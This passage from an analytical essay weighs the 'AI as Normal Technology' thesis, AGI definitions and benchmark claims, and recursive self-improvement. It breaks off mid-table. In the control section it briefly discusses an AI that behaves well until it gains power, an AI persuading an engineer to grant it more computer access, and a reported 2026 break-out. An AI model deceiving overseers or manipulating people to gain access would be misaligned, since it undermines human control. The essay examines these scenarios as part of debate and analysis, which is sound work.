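- People can keep AI under control without aligning it, which "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

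None of these follows from the core thesis. Nuclear weapons also do most of their harm when somebody uses them, after a long chain of decisions, yet they have been very hard to control. To show that AI will be easy to control, Narayanan and Kapoor need premises about what AI will be able to do and how carefully people will use it.

### The trouble with the word

Some critics of the word "normal" agree with much of the thesis. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), said he was deeply sympathetic but worried that the word implies AI behaves in ways we understand. For about a day in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered most questions, whatever their subject, with discredited claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Electricity doesn't behave like this, and neither do ordinary programs, which follow their instructions even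 when the programmer has made a mistake. A chatbot's developers add instructions and then find out what it does with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to such complaints in the guide. They said that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that the social effects of powerful technologies are usually hard to foresee. They wrote that "in an ideal world" a better title would have been "AI as Technology", but they kept "normal" to signal an alternative to the view that AI is an exception to everything we know about technology.

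That admission is to their credit, but it also shows that the word "normal" was there to persuade, since "AI is technology" would persuade nobody. In a 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who admires the work, praised the phrase for its persuasive effect. He predicted that it would cause "constructive misinterpretation" and called it a "rhetorical shrink ray" that reduces grandiose claims to their proper size. He also thought it rightly puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology.

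Whoever makes an unusual claim should support it, but calling AI "normal" doesn't establish who is making one. Alexander could say that people have never before built machines that do most kinds of intellectual work, and that anyone who expects the result to resemble electricity is making the unusual claim. Deciding between these views requires comparing AI with earlier technologies, including both similarities and differences. If the word "normal" persuades a reader to skip that comparison, it has worked as a persuasive definition.

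Narayanan and Kapoor used the word "normal" fairly by Aberdein's criterion, which requires a definer to disclose and justify the theory behind a definition. They compared AI to electricity in the essay's second sentence and explained the rest at length. A politician who says "AI is just a normal technology" to dismiss a question about safety has not met that requirement.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a later joint statement from the two sides, says that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. This makes the slogan conditional. Most people who repeat it leave out the condition, which is another case of hedge drift.

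### Forecasting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor offer their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as tests of their view. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where speed is decisive. But they think human performance in many other areas is already close to a limit set by chance, which they call "irreducible error".

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, shows what this means. A forecaster gives an event a probability *p*. The score is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the best probability anyone could give with the available information is *q*, the expected score is

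(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can reduce the first term by judging better, but reducing the second requires more information. Suppose *q* is 0.70, a team of experts forecasts 0.60, and an AI forecasts 0.68.

| Forecaster | Avoidable error | Irreducible error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.2200 |
| AI | 0.0004 | 0.2100 | 0.2104 |

The AI's score is only about 4 per cent better, yet it has eliminated 96 per cent of the avoidable error. Whether it has "meaningfully" outperformed the team depends on which figure matters. The difference is trivial to someone reading about one election, but a fund that bets on thousands of events could make a lot of money from it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that making their predictions precise would take some care, and they didn't specify how large a difference would refute them.

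Alexander accepted that some forecasting error is irreducible but saw no reason for the limit to fall exactly at human ability. Someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the accuracy of professional pundits. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who do better, and researchers have found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander added that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters.

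Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had misunderstood them, and that they had never claimed biology fixes human ability. They think people get better at forecasting by using data, training and tools, and that even with simple tools a trained team can forecast nearly as well as the data allow. So Alexander's history of improvement doesn't contradict them, although it shows how easily people mistake the best performance so far for the limit.

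Their reply also made the prediction harder to test. The essay let the human teams use "simple automated tools", but in the guide Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison. If the human team may consult the AI it is competing with, it can copy the AI's forecasts and never do worse. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, makes this objection to the essay's broader claim that AI is not more intelligent than people acting with its help. It calls that claim "approximately true by construction", since any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people who use it.

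The same reply describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. A fair test of the forecasting prediction, as Narayanan and Kapoor made it, would require an AI to beat trained teams on geopolitical questions, not just members of the public or a single expert. The rules would have to specify in advance which tools the teams could use and how large a difference would count. If the teams could use the latest language models, the tournament would instead test whether people add anything to AI.

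### Persuading people against their interests

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The human opponents in the new study were trained, as the prediction requires, but it is less clear that the donations went against the donors' self-interest. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier experiment, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because the sum was small and people often give to charity voluntarily. They can make the same objection to the new study, and they did not invent it to escape the result, since they first made it more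 than a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands as worded, but the reason they gave for it looks much weaker. They named persuasion as an area where people already perform close to the limit. If professional canvassers were close to the limit of persuasion in general, nothing could be nearly three times as effective. They could say that the limit applies only when people have a lot to lose, but they would need to explain why.

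The narrower prediction is also less reassuring than it sounds. They wrote that controlling AI would be much easier if superhuman persuasion turned out to be "an unfounded concern". But an AI that wanted more access to a company's computers would not have to persuade an engineer to harm herself. It might persuade her that the access would help a sick child. Anyone who now defends the narrow prediction against the new evidence, then repeats that superhuman persuasion is nothing to worry about, would be retreating to a motte and returning to the bailey.

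### Control and "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor say that control isn't hard, and they have many methods in mind. Companies can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what it needs, and install the software equivalent of circuit breakers. They also think businesses will filter out dangerous systems. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, businesses would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. A system might instead behave well until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that AI can help detect it.

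Alexander agreed that these methods are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people. He doubted that they would hold against something much more capable, and compared relying on them to relying on a good password when a national intelligence service is after you. He pointed out that intelligence agencies have excellent security and still have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI will ever be that capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that external limits, such as the time it takes to run experiments on people, would remain even if AI could improve its own design.

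The break-out of July 2026 counts against them to some extent. They expect problems to show up in low-stakes tests, and this one did, but the test itself did damage outside the company. One could answer that OpenAI had neglected precautions that are easy to take. That would save the claim that control isn't hard, at the expense of another premise, that developers and users have good enough reasons to take the precautions. (Narayanan and Kapoor do say that regulation should fill any gaps the market leaves.)

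"AI as normal technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out by further observation or research. Its example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. The paper doesn't consider nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to tell us whether it will happen.

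In everyday use, "speculative" suggests a flimsy guess. As Narayanan and Kapoor define it, calling catastrophic misalignment speculative means only that research might show the risk to be zero. That is a good argument for doing the research, and astronomers didn't ignore the asteroid YR4 while they were measuring it. Alexander read the definition as advice to neglect such risks, though he conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor "make no explicit recommendations" to that effect. In fact, they call for more funding for research on AI risks and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a central aim. Alexander's warning that being unsure of a danger is no reason to act as if we were safe is a better answer to people who use "speculative" as an insult.

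He also doubted that the distinction works. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and unknown facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan, could change their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some uncertainty is easier to remove than the rest, but most real risks involve both kinds.

### Whether Narayanan and Kapoor shift between claims

It is easy to quote both weak and strong claims from Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. They call the core thesis weak, then repeat a few pages later that control is not particularly hard. But they also say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. People who retreat to a motte don't usually point out that accepting it leaves the bailey undefended. By the six tests for a fair charge, this is not a motte-and-bailey, because they offer premises for the strong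 claims and nobody has shown them abandoning those claims under challenge and then returning to them.

In one careless passage of the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who shares their understanding of how AI affects society "subscribe[s] to the normal technology thesis". That would include many people who agree that businesses adopt technology slowly but have no opinion about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Ohm made a similar point when he said that the phrase creates "a very big tent". The number of people who subscribe to the thesis in this sense is evidence for the weak claim at most.

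The policy advice in "AI as Normal Technology" depends partly on its strong claims. The paper recommends early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks, which it says would help whatever happens. More cautiously, it also recommends that governments encourage companies to release powerful models openly, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Yet it tells policymakers to prefer measures that would do no harm if the assumptions behind them proved false. By that standard, recommending open release requires a separate argument, either that superintelligence is very unlikely or that restrictions would be worse. The paper argues that restrictions would be worse because they are almost impossible to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. Critics should address that argument rather than the title.

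### Three versions of the distraction argument

Narayanan and Kapoor used to say that worrying about superintelligence distracts from more immediate harms, and have since openly repudiated that view. Many other sceptics still hold it. They may mean any of these:

- Attention and money are limited, so we should deal with the most urgent harms first.
- Talk about extinction has in fact reduced the attention that present harms receive.
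- AI companies promote talk about extinction in order to avoid regulation.

The first is the easiest to defend. In May 2023 many researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that most of the signatories must think runaway AI is some way off, or they would be demanding that companies shut down their data centres. It concludes that, if so, we should give more weight to nearer dangers. The Wire Science carried a similar argument, noting that the word "priority" in the statement implies that resources are finite. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources.

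This is a reasonable position, and it doesn't imply that the risk of extinction is small. But it does need a premise about where extra effort would achieve the most. That depends on more than urgency, since a distant problem may take decades to solve, and a small, neglected field may gain more from one new researcher than a crowded one would. Anyone who prioritizes either present harms or extinction has to weigh these considerations.

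The word "distract" can hide the need for that premise. A phone distracts a driver because she ought to be watching the road. Saying that extinction distracts people from bias in hiring software likewise assumes that they ought to be thinking about bias. If extinction were the greater danger, the same shift of attention would be an improvement. The neutral description is that one subject has taken attention from another. That would still have to be shown, and it wouldn't settle whether the shift was bad.

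### Whether extinction talk crowds out other concerns

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) In their version, talk about existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
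3. It lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

A second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, since it would have both attracted investors and alarmed people. Executives are prominent in policy debates, as they are in most industries, though they usually play risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and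 other current problems in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues' answers are mostly persuasive, but they set up the distraction argument in a way that makes it easier to refute. Their version requires all four effects to be real, although a critic needs only one of them to claim that extinction talk distracts. Newsom's decisions show that a legislature can deal with present harms while people are discussing extinction, but they are weaker evidence than they look because they don't show how many more such laws it would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction talk may distract somewhat. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might help with present harms and do nothing about existential ones, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to choose.

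They also reject the assumption that attention is always fixed. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 of them on present harms. Then alarm about extinction brings in new readers, and the total rises to 200, with 100 on present harms. A critic who looks only at the share devoted to present harms would see distraction, because it has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, even though there are 20 more articles about them. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as concern about existential risk rose.

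Unlike trends such as these, an experiment can show what would have happened otherwise. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which had concerned them more to begin with.

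That is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time, but weaker evidence about institutions. Reading a headline takes seconds and leaves room for other worries, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition. Committee timetables and research grants are therefore the places to look for evidence that extinction talk has crowded out other work.

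Vague terms make the dispute harder to settle. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and worried writers use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. One executive they cite treated "existential threats" and "long-term risks" as equivalent and contrasted both with "immediate" ones. But severity and timing are separate. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen that causes a catastrophic pandemic next year, and bias in software could last for a century. A critic who wants policymakers to prioritize near-term harms may therefore want them to work on some catastrophic risks now.

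### Extinction as an industry strategy

The boldest version of the distraction claim is about motives. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compared AI companies with cigarette makers. At a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, tobacco executives decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives use a new tactic, drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem fit to manage them. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar case, calling such talk "a sophisticated apparatus of power" that turns immediate questions about corporate accountability into abstract ones.

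Kayser-Bril offers evidence about motive and timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised the American companies' voluntary rules. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

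The executives' behaviour was convenient for them, but it doesn't show what they believed. Suppose 80 per cent of executives who sincerely feared extinction would sign a public warning, and so would 80 per cent of those who merely wanted to avoid regulation. A signature would then be no evidence of which kind of executive had signed. Failing to pause is slightly better evidence of insincerity, but a sincere executive might also carry on if she thought her competitors would.

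The link between extinction talk and weaker laws is also uncertain. Von der Leyen may have changed her mind for other reasons, such as fear that European companies would fall behind. When Newsom vetoed the California bill, he cited burdens on the state's AI companies and harm to innovation, the traditional objections to regulation. And as Swoboda and colleagues point out, companies that want to avoid regulation take a risk when they tell politicians their product might kill everyone.

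In the tobacco case, Kayser-Bril can point to a meeting and a decision. For AI, he writes that executives may have agreed on their strategy in secret, but that they more likely "saw the power" of the narrative and pushed ahead. He gives up the idea of a conspiracy but still maintains that companies use the narrative deliberately, so a motte-and-bailey charge against him fails. He lacks proof, which internal emails or lobbying papers could provide, as such documents have for other industries.

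Even proof that AI companies use extinction talk strategically would not show that the risk is small. A company can exploit a real danger, as sellers of burglar alarms do, and many people who warn about extinction have no AI company to protect. The claim about strategy supports the narrower recommendation that governments shouldn't let companies decide which risks to regulate, and people worried about extinction can accept that.

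A sceptic would be making a motte-and-bailey move if they called extinction talk an industry trick, responded to a request for evidence by saying that attention is limited, and later called it a trick again. Limited attention is not evidence of a trick. But the claim about attention and the claim about a trick mostly come from different writers, and it would be unfair to hold Brookings responsible for a claim about motives that appeared in Noema.

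Reversing the sides gives the same result. Suppose a campaigner worried about extinction said that researchers emphasise biased algorithms because their grants depend on it, and that this distracts the public from the risk of extinction. Her opponents would ask for evidence that the researchers were insincere and that their work had reduced concern about extinction. They would also say that biased algorithms do harm whatever the researchers' motives are.

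## "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" as announced milestones

Whether a company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on both what its system can do and what "AGI" means. The same goes for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to make better AI. In September 2026, technology executives announced that AGI had arrived and that recursive self-improvement was starting. Each term can describe a modest development or a momentous one, so an announcement can be true in one sense and unproven in another.

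### What each definition of AGI would establish

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To show that a system met this definition, OpenAI would have to compare it with people across a wide range of jobs. If the system outperformed them, everyone would have reason to expect enormous changes in employment.

OpenAI also needed a definition for its contract with Microsoft, because Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report that the 2023 version of the contract counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than intelligence but has little to do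 with generality. The definition might include a narrow program that was extremely good at selling advertisements and exclude one with the abilities of an ordinary adult.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement, and it could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. A panel was a sensible safeguard, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. But the announcement didn't include the standard the experts would apply.

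The question lost most of its contractual importance in April 2026, when OpenAI said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI could no longer end the payments by declaring AGI, but it also didn't have to convince a panel that it had reached AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and Song's co-authors include Bengio, Tegmark and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI. The paper uses a standard theory of human mental abilities to divide intelligence into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. An AI must score 100 per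 cent to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not its economic effects, so a system could meet their definition but not the charter's, or the reverse. A program that excelled at most paid work but couldn't keep a musical beat would be AGI by the charter's definition but not by theirs, because rhythm is one of the abilities they test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the Hendrycks definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could score 100 per cent without the autonomy that the charter requires.

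A score of 57 per cent also doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way to AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A system with full marks in the other nine areas would score 90 per cent even if it forgot everything it was told from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with geometric means, which multiply the scores together and then take a root, so any very low score pulls the result down sharply. GPT-4 scored 0, 67, 100 and 33 on the four parts of reading and writing. The ordinary average is 50, and the geometric mean is 2.2. (A zero would make the whole product zero, so the calculation must replace it with a tiny number.) Which average is better depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. It is hard to see what could make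 up for an inability to learn, though good comprehension can make up for poor spelling.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used a much lower standard when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that could create a popular app worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) noted that nobody can agree what the term means.

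| Definition | What meeting it would establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | AI could do most of what people are paid for | whether it learns and thinks as broadly as a person |
| Able to earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI could pay its early investors in full | whether the system is general |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten areas | AI has a person's range of mental abilities | whether it acts unprompted, and how far it changes the economy |
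| Creates a company worth $1 billion | AI can produce at least one commercial success | whether it can keep a business going |

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a more cautious remark, that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and "it might be about this model".

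Three days later Huang wrote on the social network X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang did not mention his earlier test, the billion-dollar company. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, since his company sells AI chips, but that is a reason to ask for his evidence, not to think him wrong.

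OpenAI's evidence included a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public to see how many actions people need. The foundation published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

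Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The gap was wider at the "low" setting, which gave Astra less computing time to reason. There it scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

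Both scores are fair, but they suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because they all face the same conditions. The Provider Adapter may be better for comparing Astra with people, since a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. OpenAI had argued for such features before Astra's public release, so it did not invent the objection to defend Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, objected that the official harness understated the ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

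The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own coverage had done the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

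Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement, said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected efficiency of this kind to keep separating people from AI, and it reported that it had been wrong. But it did not make the far stronger claim of human parity in general, though the qualification "on the benchmark" was easy to lose. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

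ARC Prize therefore wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and reminded readers that it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That position is consistent. A pass is strong evidence of AGI only if lesser systems would fail. Suppose someone gave Astra a 10 per cent chance of being AGI before seeing the result, and thought that any AGI would pass but that a lesser system had a 50 per cent chance of passing. After a pass, they should raise their estimate to about 18 per cent. This calculation assumes that a pass with the Provider Adapter counts, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

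Marcus reached a similar verdict on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance, but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task". He also predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he later argued that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate.

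### Moved goalposts and corrections

Marcus also said he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. The consultancy Forrester complained in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

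Forrester has the order wrong. The bet came before both Astra and the definition of October 2025, so Marcus did not devise it to avoid admitting defeat. Roytburg also presents the list of ten tasks as a way of making the definition concrete, although the list is older. But a critic with two old standards can still cite whichever one AI hasn't met. One of the tasks is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition covers abilities that well-educated adults frequently have, so failing this task would not show that Astra falls short of the definition. Another task, laughing at the right moments in a film, is a much better test of ordinary human ability.

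The date of a requirement is therefore useful evidence but doesn't settle the matter. It also matters whether the critic had agreed to the earlier test, and whether the new requirement follows from what people wanted the test to measure. Suppose a driving school promises a licence to anyone who can drive around a car park, then demands that a student who has done so also drive on a motorway. The school has broken its promise, but the student may still be unable to drive safely on a motorway, and the school would be right to correct its test for the next student. People who ask whether Astra is AGI mostly want to know what it can do, so they have good reason to welcome a better test even when the people who set the old one have treated OpenAI unfairly by changing it.

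By these standards ARC Prize did not move the goalposts, because it had never promised to accept a perfect score as proof. Marcus is more open to that charge. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so behaviour alone can't show that a system has general intelligence. Yet the definition Marcus signed in 2025 is based on test performance, and under it a score of 100 per cent "signifies AGI". If a system earned that score and he rejected it because of how it worked inside, he would be moving the goalposts, unless he first withdrew the definition. This hasn't happened so far. Forrester itself noted that what Astra learns during a run disappears afterwards, which suggests that Astra would do badly in the area where GPT-5 scored zero.

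Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously "across domains". It divided AGI into four stages. In the first, "competent AGI", a system would work within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester published this a year before Astra, which counts in its favour. But the first stage lacks the generality and autonomy that Forrester's definition requires, so a reader who hears from Forrester that "AGI is here" will expect more than the stage describes. "Early progress towards AGI" would be a better name for the stage.

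### Who has used the word fairly

"AGI" is a good candidate for a persuasive definition because the term is vague and people have attached hopes and fears to it for decades, so a product benefits from being called AGI. Aberdein's criterion requires anyone who redefines a term to disclose the theory behind the new definition and justify keeping the old word. This separates acceptable redefinitions from misleading ones fairly well.

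Hendrycks and colleagues meet this requirement. They explain their theory of intelligence, list the tasks and say what they have left out. They keep the term because people already use "general intelligence" for a broad range of mental abilities. The charter also states its standard openly. The reported profit definition was acceptable between two companies that both knew what they had signed, but it would have been misleading in a public announcement that AGI had arrived.

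In March Huang disclosed his definition but gave little reason for calling a short-lived app "general intelligence". In September he gave no definition, so nobody can judge whether he had one that justified the term. Brockman was more open, saying he was giving a personal opinion. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That description doesn't specify what Astra would have to do to qualify, and it fits badly with a charter that sets a test anybody could try to apply.

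Tech Trenches added that OpenAI's own GDPval, a test made up of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, is much closer to the charter's definition than ARC-AGI-3 is, but OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. A company that says it may have reached AGI should at least compare its system with its own definition, though the newsletter accepts that the omission proves nothing about Astra. A high score wouldn't prove anything either, because the tasks are much shorter than a real job. A second OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", would be even harder to apply. A critic interviewed by Information Age asked which humans the systems had to be smarter than, and at what.

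Quattrociocchi and colleagues come closest to accusing anyone of a persuasive definition. They say that "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that others redefined it, "weakening the term", as commercial incentives grew. They object to definitions based on benchmarks and to those based on economically useful work. The charge fits Huang's app but fits OpenAI's charter poorly. OpenAI published the charter a year before its partnership with Microsoft, and outperforming people at most valuable work is harder than matching one educated adult.

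They also cite studies that found small economic gains from AI, which they think are hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But firms might take years to reorganise around even a very capable system, as they did with electricity, so slow gains are weak evidence about what the system can do.

None of these critics uses Stevenson's term, and nobody in the dispute over Astra seems to have called it a motte-and-bailey. Brockman made both a weak claim, that he personally thinks OpenAI has reached AGI, and a strong one, that the AGI era has begun, at the same event. The charge would be premature without evidence that he retreated to the personal opinion when challenged and later announced AGI as a fact again.

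### A dialogue with two names

Governments face a similar choice of words. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* that China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the American term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

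"AI" covers everything from chatbots to weapons. "Superintelligence" refers to systems that nobody claims to have built, and it suggests that the two governments are meeting about a historic danger or prize. The talks could have the same agenda under either name, so it is a mistake to cite the American name as proof that both governments expect superintelligence soon, or the Chinese name as proof that Beijing doesn't take the prospect seriously. The agenda and any commitments from the talks will be better evidence.

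### Two claims about recursive self-improvement

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" both for the weak claim that AI speeds up AI research and for the strong claim that a self-sustaining loop is under way, in which each generation of AI builds a better one without needing people.

In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how much of its own research AI was doing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors "without humans driving each step". Anthropic said that AI had not yet crossed this threshold but might do so sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) described AI systems that "build, test and improve themselves", without saying how much people still do.

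A month earlier, PJ Media (2026), a conservative news site, had used the term for something much weaker. It quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". PJ Media said this was known as recursive self-improvement. By that standard, recursive self-improvement began when engineers first used computers to design better computers. Clark went on to say that a technology that generates its own ideas for how to improve itself would be new.

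The weak claim is well supported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. But even if AI writes all the code, people can still choose the experiments, judge the results and decide what to build next.

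In September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he meant the weak claim, this was nothing new, but the strong one would have gone much further than what Anthropic had said in June. "Starting" also allows a third reading, that AI is taking over some of the steps that would one day make up a self-sustaining loop. He could show which he meant by saying whether AI would keep improving if everyone who works on AI research stopped tomorrow.

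### How much feedback makes a loop

A simple model shows how far apart the two claims are. Suppose that people working alone would produce one unit of progress a month, and that every unit of progress lets AI contribute a further *f* units. Those *f* units make AI better again, which adds *f*² units, and so on. When *f* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*).

| Feedback strength, *f* | Progress for each unit that people produce | Share of progress due to AI |
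|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 0.26 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 90% |
| 1 or more | no limit | |

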